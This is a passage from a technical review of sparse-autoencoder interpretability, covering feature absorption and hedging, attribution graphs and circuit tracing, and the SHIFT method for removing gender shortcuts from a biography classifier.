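For example, a small dictionary might have a "female" latent that fires on all 100 biographies of women in a sample, 20 of which are about actresses. If a larger dictionary instead has separate latents for groups such as actresses, women in politics and women in science, the "female" latent has split. If the larger dictionary still has a latent that looks like "female", but it is silent on the 20 actresses and an "actress" latent fires on them instead, absorption has occurred. The share μ is then 20% of these biographies.

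Bussmann and colleagues found a real case much like this in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "girl" and female names, including "Lily". In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent.

Splitting is easier to notice than absorption because no single latent seems to cover the whole concept, and an auditor can then find the pieces and test them together. But the pieces may not correspond to any distinction the model makes. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Makelov and colleagues (2025) on artificial data with only two true features, each a round cloud of points. Over a wide range of sparsity penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two.

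Absorption is harder to spot. Every input that strongly activates the "female" latent is about a woman, so the label looks right. Only a test on women chosen independently of the latent would reveal the cases it misses.

### The first-letter experiment

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the problem and measured it with a task that has unambiguous answers. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", then asked for the first letter of another word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe and picked the latent whose encoder weights were most similar to the probe's, using the Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. No autoencoder's latents identified first letters as well as the probes did.

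In layer 3, one latent seemed to detect words beginning with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81 out of 1. Yet it did not fire on "short", which the probe classified correctly and the model could spell. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. That latent's atom had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much along the S direction.

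To see whether the model used this contribution, Chanin and colleagues set each latent to zero in turn and measured the score for S minus the average score for the other letters. Zeroing the "short" latent lowered this difference by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The large effect disappeared when they removed the S direction from the "short" atom and repeated the test, which shows that the "short" latent had been supplying the word's first letter.

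They counted a word as absorbed if the probe classified it correctly, none of the letter's own latents were active, and another latent, partly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the answer. Absorption occurred in every autoencoder they tested, including ones they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Average absorption rates reached about 35%, and were higher in dictionaries with more latents but fewer active at a time. Splitting also occurred but did less harm. In one dictionary, the letter L had one latent for capitals and another for lower case, and both were easy to identify.

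The rates can't be carried over to other concepts, because they come from one spelling task and depend on hand-set thresholds. Shi and colleagues also note that nobody has estimated how often the measure falsely reports absorption. It may miss real cases too, because it ignores words on which the main latent fires weakly or several latents act together. The measure stops working around layer 18, where the model has already copied the letter to the position of the answer.

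Zhang and colleagues returned to this task in 2026 with 36 autoencoders and 168,964 tokens, and found that most absorption did not occur between a parent feature and its child. In one TopK dictionary, the latent for S missed 682 tokens that begin with S. A latent for the fragment "st" absorbed 306 of these, but it also fired on "estanding", where the letters are not at the start. Nearly all the absorbing latents fired on some of the same tokens as the letter's latent, but neither latent's tokens were a subset of the other's, and about half of the tokens the absorbing latents fired on began with a different letter.

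The letter latents were also less precise than their labels. The S latent was closer to "an s near the start", and only 5% of the letter latents examined matched their letter well. An auditor's "female" latent could similarly represent something close to "female" that has no everyday name, in which case some of its misses would be due to an inaccurate label.

The same data show a weakness in the set definition of absorption, which counts every miss. Chanin and colleagues' absorption rate correlated at 0.95 with misses where another latent took over, but at only 0.15 with all misses. To show that a miss is absorption and not just a dropout from the top k, an auditor has to find the latent that took over.

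### Why training rewards absorption

Suppose a model represents "female" along (1, 0) and "actress" (apart from being female) along (0, 1). The activation is (1, 0) for most women and (1, 1) for an actress. With one atom for each feature, the autoencoder rebuilds (1, 1) by firing both latents at strength 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. If the second atom is (0.707, 0.707) instead, its latent alone can rebuild (1, 1) exactly by firing at 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41.

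For the 100 biographies, the total falls from 80 + 40 = 120 to 80 + 28.3 = 108.3, while the reconstruction error stays at zero. This reduction requires the "female" latent to be zero for actresses. Encoder weights of (1, −1) do this, giving 1 for the activation (1, 0) and 0 for (1, 1). The latent's atom is still (1, 0), which matches the model's feature perfectly, so comparing directions would not reveal that the latent fails to activate for actresses.

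Chanin and colleagues proved that training can reach full absorption gradually. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The "female" encoder weights become (1, −δ), and the second atom becomes (δ, 1). Every value of δ gives an exact reconstruction, and the penalty for an actress is 2 − δ, so each small step towards absorption lowers the loss. Their proof allows atoms of any length, so the penalty can fall to 1. With atoms of length one, the penalty is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41.

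The proof compares only dictionaries of this form, so it doesn't show that the best possible dictionary absorbs. It does show that absorption can occur without superposition, since the two feature directions are perpendicular. Replacing the L1 penalty with a limit on the number of active latents doesn't prevent absorption, because representing an actress with one latent allows another to be active within the limit. Chanin and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a BatchTopK autoencoder on artificial features.

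Absorption can also happen when the child feature sometimes occurs without the parent. In another of their artificial tests, the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time, and the parent's latent fired at only 0.67 when both features were present at strength 1. A shortcut and the concept it stands in for are often correlated about this strongly, so a latent for either may fire too weakly when both are present.

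### What this does to an audit

Suppose a classifier identifies performers from their biographies using the score s = 0.5f + a, where f is the amount of "female" in the activation and a is the amount of "actress". The word "actress" is legitimate evidence that someone performs, but using "female" as evidence is a shortcut. Suppose also that the dictionary has absorbed "female" into "actress", as above.

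| Biographies | Original score | "Female" latent deleted | Both latents deleted | Female direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 other women | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 actresses | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

Deleting the "female" latent removes the shortcut for the 80 women whose biographies it fires on and changes nothing for the 20 actresses. The measured reliance, averaged over all 100 biographies, is 0.4 instead of the true 0.5. An auditor who checked only the biographies on which the latent fires would conclude that the shortcut was gone.

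An auditor who notices the problem and deletes the "actress" latent too makes the opposite error. That latent contributes 1.41 × (0.707, 0.707) = (1, 1), so deleting it removes both the shortcut and the legitimate evidence. The score for actresses falls to 0, and the classifier can no longer recognise them. Attributing the whole drop of 1.5 to gender would also triple the apparent reliance on it. Similarly, deleting the "short" latent to remove the word's meaning would also remove information about its first letter.

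Deleting the female direction from the activation itself gives the correct score of 1 for actresses. The auditor has to know that direction, for instance from pairs of biographies that differ only in gender. Without such pairs, it still helps to test the edited model on all the women in a labelled sample, including those for whom the latent did not activate.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, but an auditor who chooses a small dictionary to reduce it faces a different problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging in *Feature Hedging*. When an autoencoder has too few latents to represent two correlated features separately, it mixes some of the second feature into the latent for the first.

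To see why, suppose the dictionary for the biographies has room for only one atom. If the atom is (1, 0), the rebuilt activation has a squared error of 1 for each of the 20 actresses and no error for the 80 other women, so the average is 0.2. Turning the atom slightly towards "actress" adds a small error for the other women but reduces the error for the actresses by more. The average error is lowest, at about 0.153, when the atom is (0.97, 0.23). In a toy experiment with the same proportions, Chanin and colleagues found that the trained latent contained about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first, which agrees with this calculation.

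The inputs on which a latent fires don't reveal hedging. This latent fires on all 100 women whether its atom is (1, 0) or (0.97, 0.23), so "female" is an accurate label either way. But deleting it from a biography of a woman who isn't an actress lowers the performer score by 0.70, when the classifier's true reliance on "female" is 0.5. The difference comes from the atom's small "actress" component. If two features tend to exclude each other, the latent instead picks up a negative amount of the second, and the same audit would understate the classifier's reliance on the first.

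| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A general latent is silent on some cases | One latent mixes two features |
| Cause | Pressure to use few latents | Pressure to reduce reconstruction error |
| Gets worse with | More latents | Fewer latents |
| Encoder weights and atom | Come to differ | Change in the same way |
| Features affected | A parent and child, or nearly so | Any correlated pair |

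To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training. If the old atoms had contained parts of the features that the new latents learned, the extra training should remove those parts. They measured how far the old atoms shifted along the new ones, and subtracted the shift along random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much worse with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tried. In a case study, they added a single latent, which learned to detect style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most was a detector for "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link to style sheets.

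A different calculation concerns whole families of concepts. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, ask when it is cheaper for a dictionary to keep "fruit" and drop "apple", "banana" and "pear". They call this absorption as well, although here the specific latents are lost and the general one survives. Each fruit's direction consists of a shared fruit direction plus a part of its own with squared length α², and each active latent costs λ. If k fruits are present, separate latents cost λk and leave no error. A single "fruit" latent costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The single latent is therefore cheaper when

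λ > α²k/(k − 1).

With α² = 0.5, the threshold is 1 for two fruits and 0.625 for five. With one fruit, separate latents are always better, so the formula doesn't cover a token that mentions only an apple. In artificial data, trained TopK autoencoders switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. The paper also argues that hedging can't explain its results on Pythia-160M, because encoder weights and atoms had a median cosine similarity of 0.94. But a high similarity isn't evidence against hedging, which changes both in the same way.

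### Concepts that need several dimensions

A single atom can't represent some concepts, even when nothing else interferes. Suppose a model places the days of the week evenly around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). An auditor who reads only the first axis can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, because both are at 0.62. Deleting that axis doesn't remove the concept, because each day still has a different position on the second. To test whether the model relies on the day, the auditor has to delete the whole plane.

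Engels and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues review, found such circles for days and months in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, replacing only the circular part of an activation with the circular part from another prompt had most of the effect of replacing the entire activation. But finding a circle does not prove that the model uses it, since GPT-2 has a clean circle for days but answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly. A circle for months also does not prove that months are a single two-dimensional feature, since Prieto and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features.

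Dictionaries tend to cover these shapes with many overlapping latents, each for a small region. Bhalla and colleagues (2026) found that dictionaries of five designs, trained on Llama 3.1 8B, used far more latents for a shape than the shape had dimensions. To represent years, most dictionaries learned some latents for the last digit and others for the decade. An auditor who deleted these latents one at a time might see only small effects and conclude that the model hardly used the year.

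### Proposed remedies

The best-tested remedy for absorption is the nested, or Matryoshka, autoencoder. Bussmann and colleagues order the latents and train nested groups of them, from the first few up to the full dictionary, to each reconstruct the activation on its own. Suppose the smallest group contains only the "female" latent. If that latent does not fire for an actress, the group's squared error is 2, and if it fires at strength 1, the error is 1. The extra loss therefore penalises the latent's failure to fire on actresses, which ordinary training rewards.

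In an artificial hierarchy, nested dictionaries recovered parent and child features almost exactly, while an ordinary autoencoder suppressed the parent features. On Gemma-2-2B, they reduced absorption considerably but made reconstruction slightly worse. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises results from SAEBench, a standard set of tests, in which nested dictionaries also showed less splitting and composition than other designs. They were among the best at removing a chosen concept or a spurious correlation, but they were no better at learning the same features from one training run to the next.

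The removal scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the tests use the same probes to choose which latents to delete and to judge the result. According to Shi and colleagues, a 2026 audit by Chanin ran these tests on a reference dictionary with exactly the right feature strengths, and that dictionary ranked below 11 of 35 trained ones.

Nesting also brings back hedging, because the smallest groups act as very narrow dictionaries. Absorption subtracts the child from the parent's encoder weights, while hedging adds it, so *Feature Hedging* proposes giving the smaller groups less weight in the loss to make the two errors roughly cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents. On Gemma-2-2B, making each group's weight about 0.75 times that of the next larger one improved several scores compared with both ordinary dictionaries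 and equally weighted nested ones. However, no single weighting can balance the errors for every pair of features, because the right balance depends on how often the two features occur together.

It is also unclear how well a hierarchy fits what models represent. In a study of first letters, Zhang and colleagues found that only 0.8% of 58,104 pairs of nested concepts kept their nesting in the dictionary. The prefix "tw", for instance, fell inside the region for "w" rather than the one for "t". They suggest dictionaries in which a latent can have several parents, but have not yet built one.

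For concepts with several dimensions, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) replaces single atoms with blocks of atoms. The sparsity limit counts active blocks, so a block with two atoms can represent any day on the circle and still count as one. Another penalty discourages using more dimensions per block than needed. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, one block can hold a whole feature and the best solutions recover the feature's subspace. The proof covers only the minimum of the training objective on unlimited data, which training may not reach, and it doesn't address absorption between separate concepts.

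An auditor with an existing dictionary can group its latents and delete the whole subspace that a group spans. In Llama 3.1 8B, grouping latents by statistics on which ones fire together separated those for colours, days and temperatures, but grouping them by the cosine similarity of their atoms did not. *HiPACE* offers some support for working with groups. Pushing Pythia's activations along a family's shared direction made the category's name more likely, but pushing along a child's direction had the same median effect. The experiment shows that the family's subspace matters, but it does not identify a parent atom within it.

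Deleting a subspace works for the days of the week but not for the actresses, because the atoms (1, 0) and (0.707, 0.707) span the whole plane, and removing their span also removes the legitimate evidence. For absorbed concepts, an auditor can instead add up what every active latent contributes along the female direction. The "female" latent contributes 1 for each of the 80 other women, and the "actress" latent contributes 1.41 × 0.707 = 1 for each actress, so the total is right for all 100 women. *A is for Absorption* suggests a similar sum for detecting absorption in later layers. This method requires a labelled direction, so it can correct the measurement of a suspected shortcut but can't find a new one.

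## Tracing an output back through features to the input

An auditor who doesn't yet suspect a particular shortcut has to work backwards from the output. Thousands of latents may be active across the model's layers, so the auditor needs to find the few that affected the output, and then the words or image regions that activated them.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) first make the latents part of the model's computation. The rebuilt activation plus the reconstruction error exactly equals the original activation, so researchers can replace the activation with this sum while the model runs without changing the output. They can then alter one latent, or the error, and run the rest of the model with that change.

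Keeping the error in the sum matters when the dictionary lacks an atom for a feature, as it did for trees in the bird classifier. If setting the error to zero changes the score, the auditor learns that the dictionary is missing something important, but not what it is.

### The indirect effect and two ways to estimate it

To measure how much a latent matters, Marks and colleagues choose a number m that summarises the output, change the latent, and run the rest of the model. The indirect effect is

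IE = m after the intervention − m before it.

One of their examples uses the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers". Here m is the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". They run the model on "The teacher", but set one latent to the activation it has on "The teachers". If m rises from −2 to −0.5, the latent's indirect effect is 1.5. When there is no matching second input, they set the latent to zero instead.

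Measuring every effect this way takes one run per latent and token position. Marks and colleagues trained 19 autoencoders on Pythia-70M, covering the embeddings and three places in each of its six layers. By their figures, about 1,900 latents across all 19 autoencoders fire on an average token, so a ten-token sentence would need about 19,000 runs. They therefore estimate the effects from gradients.

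Attribution patching, the cheaper estimate, multiplies the slope of m with respect to the latent by the planned change in the latent:

IE ≈ slope at the original activation × (new activation − original activation).

This takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates the slopes for all latents together. The other estimate, integrated gradients, averages the slope over ten evenly spaced points between the new and the original activation. It takes more compute because researchers have to repeat the calculation at each point and can't handle a latent and the later latents it influences in the same pass.

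The two estimates can differ widely when the output levels off. For example, a latent for open water might have an activation of 4 in a classifier that adds the activation to the waterbird score but caps its contribution at 1. The slope at 4 is zero. Integrated gradients averages the slope over ten points: 0, 0.4, 0.8 and so on up to 3.6. The slope is 1 at the first three and 0 at the other seven, so the average is 0.3.

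| Method | Calculation | Effect of setting the latent to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Actual ablation | 0 − 1 | −1 |
| Attribution patching | 0 × (0 − 4) | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 0.3 × (0 − 4) | −1.2 |

Attribution patching would drop this latent from the list, although the latent accounts for water's whole contribution to the score. Integrated gradients is slightly off because it samples only ten points, and it approaches −1 with more steps.

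Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching was accurate for most latents and errors on real sentences. However, it underestimated effects in the first layer's MLP and the early residual stream (the running total that each stage of a transformer reads and adds to). This is probably because a change in an early layer passes through all the later nonlinear steps, any of which can level off. Swapping one word for another is also a large change near the input, and attribution patching relies on a slope, which describes only small changes. Integrated gradients was much more accurate in these places, so Marks and colleagues used it for their main experiments.

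### The subject-verb agreement test

Marks and colleagues first tried the method on four kinds of sentence in which Pythia-70M had to choose a verb form that agreed with the subject, sometimes across a distracting phrase. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb should be "does", not "do". The researchers kept the latents and errors with estimated effects above a threshold and called them a circuit.

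They judged each circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that it reproduces. To measure this, they set everything outside the circuit to its average value and compared the result with the full model and with an empty circuit, in which everything is at its average:

faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m with the empty circuit) / (m with the full model − m with the empty circuit).

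If m averages 3.0 for the full model, 0.2 for the empty circuit and 2.3 for the circuit being tested, faithfulness is 2.1/2.8 = 0.75. Completeness measures how much the circuit leaves out. It applies the same formula to everything except the circuit, so a low score is good. If the rest of the model gives an average m of 0.48, the score is 0.1, meaning that little of the performance remains without the circuit.

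Fewer than 100 latents and errors explained most of the behaviour, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. Removing a few nodes from the latent circuits destroyed the model's performance on the task, while getting the same effect with neurons required removing hundreds. Raters scored the interpretability of latents in one of these circuits at 62 out of 100 on average, compared with 30 for neurons.

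The size comparison is biased in favour of the latents, because each error counts as one node even though it contains everything the dictionary missed at that place, in all 512 dimensions. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and also report results without the errors. Removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model, while removing the errors in the attention and MLP outputs disrupted it less. They also measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because latents in earlier layers tend to respond to particular words, which differ between the sentences used to find the circuit and those used to test it.

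A circuit small enough to read explained much less. The circuit for agreement across a relative clause had 86 nodes, all of them labelled, but a faithfulness of only 0.21. Some of its latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the end of the clause, where the model moves the information about number. A latent that fires on "like", at the end of the clause, may therefore depend on the subject "athlete", four words earlier, so the position where a latent fires is not enough to identify the input that caused it to fire.

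### Attribution graphs

To follow the information back, researchers need the connections between latents as well as their effects on the output. Marks and colleagues estimated these with gradients too. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, instead set up the calculation so that the direct connections are linear for any given prompt:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents read from one layer and help to rebuild the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, and use it in place of the MLPs.
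2. For the prompt under study, they add back the reconstruction errors, so the outputs match the original model exactly. They also fix the normalisation factors and the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from earlier tokens.
3. They calculate each connection as the source latent's activation times a weight. If the source has an activation of 2 and the weight is 0.4, it contributes 0.8 to the target. These contributions add up to the target's value before its threshold.
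4. They remove the nodes and connections with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the share of the behaviour explained by 20%.

The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are input tokens, active latents at particular positions, errors and possible output tokens. Its paths lead from the output back to the words of the prompt.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, using a transcoder with 30 million latents. In one example, the model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They grouped latents with similar roles and traced the answer back along two paths. "Dallas" activated latents for Texas, "capital" activated latents that promote naming a capital, and both groups promoted "Austin". They also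 found a more direct path to the answer.

The graph describes the substitute model that uses the transcoder, so the researchers tested it by changing the same groups of latents in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents, barely affected the latents for naming a capital, and made the model name other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". These tests are good evidence that the output depends on an intermediate representation of the state.

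The example is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some failures would matter in an audit, because a graph can leave out an input that affected the output:

- **Attention.** The graph records what a token passed on, but not why the model attended to it. When Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph led back to the letter B and did not explain how the model had picked out 1945.
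- **Suppression.** Only active latents appear. If an input matters because it switches off a latent that would otherwise have changed the answer, the graph doesn't show this by default.
- **Errors.** An error node has no incoming connections, so the trail ends there. Almost all the nodes on the words of one deliberately garbled request for malware were errors, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the model's refusal back to the words.

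### From image patches to a class

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and treat them as a language model treats tokens. With a couple of hundred patches, a graph of all their interactions is too large to read. Kim, Kim and colleagues presented a simpler graph in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (NeurIPS 2025). They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream after each layer and connected latents only between neighbouring layers, averaging over patches. The graph leaves out the details of attention but includes its effects, since attention adds its results to the residual stream.

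To build a circuit, the method starts with the latents in the last layer that matter most for the class. It then adds the latents in the previous layer with the strongest effects through those already chosen, and repeats this layer by layer back to the start of the model. It estimates these effects with attribution patching and corrects for noisy gradients, a known problem in vision transformers. Processing one image takes a few seconds.

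The table shows average faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes for 1,500 ImageNet photographs. The basic method selects latents by their total effect and has no gradient correction.

| Circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random latents | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Latents, basic method | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| Latents, full method | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Neurons, full method | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |

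The method of estimating effects matters about as much here as the choice between latents and neurons. The comparison predates the neuron-based circuits of 2026.

Kim and colleagues then examined seven ImageNet classes with known shortcuts. Photographs of freight cars, for example, often include graffiti. In the circuit for one such photograph, the latent for freight cars received input from three earlier latents, for wheels, containers and graffiti. The researchers deleted the latent for the shortcut in each class and checked how well the class score separated images of the real object from images with only the shortcut. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a random image of the object scores higher than a random image with only the shortcut. Averaged over classes, AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell only from 0.849 to 0.848. SpuFix,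 an existing method that analyses all the training images of a class, reached an AUC of 0.917.

A latent found in a single photograph therefore transferred well to other photographs of its class. However, the search was not blind, because the researchers knew these classes had shortcuts and chose photographs that contained them. Averaging over patches also removes the graffiti's location from the graph. An auditor can recover it by mapping the latent's activation patch by patch. But by the later layers, attention has mixed information between patches, so the map shows where the latent fires, not necessarily what made it fire.

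### Successors in 2026

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) applied cross-layer transcoders to images in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, training them on two CLIP models. The transcoders reproduced about 85% to 95% of the variance in the MLP outputs. Much of the final representation came from a few layers, and keeping the contributions of the top four of twelve was enough to recover the original accuracy. This narrows down which layers to examine, but doesn't identify which part of the image mattered.

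Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, looked for connections that hold across images, because a graph for one photograph can't show what a model does across a whole class. They calculated the weight between each pair of latents directly from the transcoder, then multiplied it by the share of the data on which both latents fire, because many large weights link latents that never fire together. Setting the ten most important earlier latents for a class to their averages lowered CLIP's accuracy over 50 classes from 0.60 to 0.22. Choosing the ten by their unadjusted weights lowered it only to 0.48, and choosing them at random didn't lower it. The effect was much smaller in DINO, where accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.62.

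Chen and colleagues also use these connections to flag possible shortcuts automatically, by comparing a connection's strength with how often its two latents fire together. This comes closer to an audit that doesn't start from a suspected shortcut. But the adjusted weights will tend to hide rare shortcuts. If a drain appears in one X-ray in a thousand, its connection to the diagnosis is multiplied by at most 0.001, even if the classifier relies on the drain completely in that X-ray.

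Other groups have extended attribution graphs to other kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds them for models that take both images and text, though its method still needs human experts to turn each graph into a circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds them for image generators and compares each source's influence in the graph with the effect of ablating it in the original model. The median rank correlations for three generators were 0.69, 0.64 and 0.57. Ameisen and colleagues had found 0.72 in a similar comparison between pairs of latents in a small language model. With correlations like these, a graph is useful for choosing what to test, but some highly ranked latents will turn out to have little effect.

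### When a large effect is misleading

Even a real ablation in the original model can mislead, because it may produce an activation that no input would. In the strict version of Waterbirds, every duck in the training photographs is on water. Deleting the water latent from one photograph's activations leaves a duck with no background, whereas a photograph of a duck on a lawn would also activate latents for grass. The classifier's score after the deletion may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour on lawns.

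The interventions on Haiku were further from normal operation. To change the output, Lindsey and colleagues often had to set latents to negative multiples of their original activations, although these latents are never negative in ordinary use. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that such strong interventions are necessary because their latents only partly capture the mechanisms. Some tests also failed. For example, activating the latents for unfamiliar names, which help trigger "I can't answer" replies, did not make Haiku refuse a question about Michael Jordan.

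Backup pathways cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the bird classifier has one latent for open water and another for reflections, each with an activation of 1, and it adds them but caps their total contribution at 1. Deleting either latent alone leaves the score unchanged, but deleting both lowers it by 1. An auditor who tested them one at a time would conclude that water didn't matter. Ameisen and colleagues warn that other parts of the model can also become active in response to an ablation and make up for some of the loss. Ablating related latents together helps, provided the auditor has found all of them.

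A latent may also respond to several inputs. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a description of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain, a headache, nausea and mildly abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. The graph led from this answer back through latents for preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication not named in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these latents, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem.

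The output clearly depended on the preeclampsia latents, but this doesn't show which of the patient's details it relied on. In the graph, pregnancy was by far the strongest input, followed by blood pressure, and the other details contributed weakly. To check whether the answer relies on blood pressure, an auditor could change only that reading, from 162/98 to a normal one, and see whether the model still asks about visual disturbances.

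### Editing the input

A model relies on a concept if changing only that concept in the input would change the output, so the final check has to be an edit to the input. An edit can act through every pathway, including backup pathways, attention and whatever the dictionary missed. The model also computes its own activations, and the result doesn't depend on whether the latents are labelled correctly.

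A small hypothetical example shows how the tests can differ. A latent labelled "water" also responds to a flat horizon, with activation 0.6 × water + 0.4 × horizon. The waterbird score is the sum of 1 for the bird, 1.5 times the latent's activation, and 0.3 × water through the reconstruction error. When water and horizon are both present at strength 1, the latent's activation is 1 and the score is 2.8.

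| Test | Latent | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the latent to zero | 0 | 1.3 | −1.5 |
| Remove the water from the photograph, keep the horizon | 0.4 | 1.6 | −1.2 |
| Keep the photograph, give the latent its activation from the edited one | 0.4 | 1.9 | −0.9 |

The classifier's reliance on water in this photograph is 1.2. Ablation overstates it because deleting the latent also deletes the horizon's contribution. The last row gives the latent's indirect effect for this edit as 0.9, or 75% of the 1.2. The remaining 0.3 passes through the error. An auditor who removed the latent to repair the classifier would leave that 0.3 of the shortcut in place and also remove the horizon's contribution.

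Text is often easy to edit into a pair of inputs that differ in one respect, since this only takes changing a number or a word, such as "teacher" to "teachers". Images have no equivalent edit, so *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) creates pairs by outlining the main object in a photograph and corrupting that region. An auditor looking for a shortcut would instead change the background and leave the object alone.

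Painting over the graffiti on a freight car also removes edges and bright colours, and may leave a smooth patch unlike anything in the training data, either of which could change the score. As a control, the auditor can paint over an equally large area of plain wall, which should barely change the score. Adding graffiti to pictures of other things tests whether it raises the freight car score. The auditor should also edit some photographs in which the graffiti is visible but its latent is inactive, since the classifier may be using the graffiti there through a part of the model that the dictionary doesn't cover.

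## Tests on shortcuts known in advance

Nobody has a list of the shortcuts that an audit should find in an ordinary classifier, so researchers grade audits by planting a shortcut themselves. They choose training examples in which some property, such as gender, predicts the label perfectly, and train a classifier on them. An auditor then looks for the shortcut through the classifier's features, without labelled examples in which the shortcut and the correct answer disagree. After the classifier is repaired, the researchers test it on a set that contains every combination of label and shortcut in equal numbers.

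In the best-known test, a classifier has to tell professors from nurses using their professional biographies. All the professors in the training data are men and all the nurses are women. The balanced set adds female professors and male nurses.

Gender and profession suggest the same answer for male professors and female nurses, but conflict for female professors and male nurses. Let a be the classifier's accuracy on profession where they agree, and c its accuracy where they conflict. Its overall accuracy on profession is (a + c)/2. Researchers also measure how often its answers match gender. Where the two conflict, a wrong answer about profession matches the person's gender, so the rate of matching gender is (a + 1 − c)/2.

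A classifier that used only gender would have a = 1 and c = 0. It would score 50% on profession, 100% on gender and 0% in its worst group. A perfect profession classifier would score 100% on profession, 50% on gender and 100% in its worst group.

The test examples have to be new, even when the training data includes a few examples that conflict with the shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that uncorrected classifiers did badly on these minority groups in new data, although they often overfit the training data and classified all of its minority examples correctly.

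### SHIFT on professional biographies

Marks and colleagues used this test to demonstrate a repair method they called SHIFT. Their classifier runs Pythia-70M on a biography, averages the activations of its second-to-last layer over all tokens, and feeds the average to a linear probe. They trained only the probe and left the language model as it was. SHIFT then works as follows:

1. Estimate from gradients how much each latent affects the classifier's accuracy on the training biographies, and keep those with a large effect. This left 67 latents.
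2. Read the passages of general text on which each latent fires most strongly, and the tokens whose probabilities change most when it is ablated. Decide whether the latent has anything to do with the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
4. If desired, retrain the probe on the same training biographies, with those latents still at zero.

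One of the 55 latents fires on female-related words in biographies of women and promotes words such as "husband" and "née". One of the latents they kept fires on "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse).

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Match with gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
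| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 latents ablated, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

We can work out a and c from the first two columns. The original classifier was right about 99% of the time where gender and profession agreed and about 24% of the time where they conflicted, so it relied mostly on gender. Ablation changed these figures to about 92% and 84%, and retraining changed them to 95% and 91%. The retraining used the same confounded biographies that had produced the shortcut, but it helped because much less gender information was left for the probe to use.

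Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with neurons, but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of them. One neuron seemed to respond to the beginnings and ends of sentences and to anything with capital letters or numbers, so they had no basis for deciding whether to remove it. Raters scored the most influential latents for this task at 82 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 36 for neurons. In a more favorable test of neurons, Marks and colleagues used the balanced labels to choose the 55 that contributed most to matching gender. After they ablated these, worst-group accuracy was still only 41.5%.

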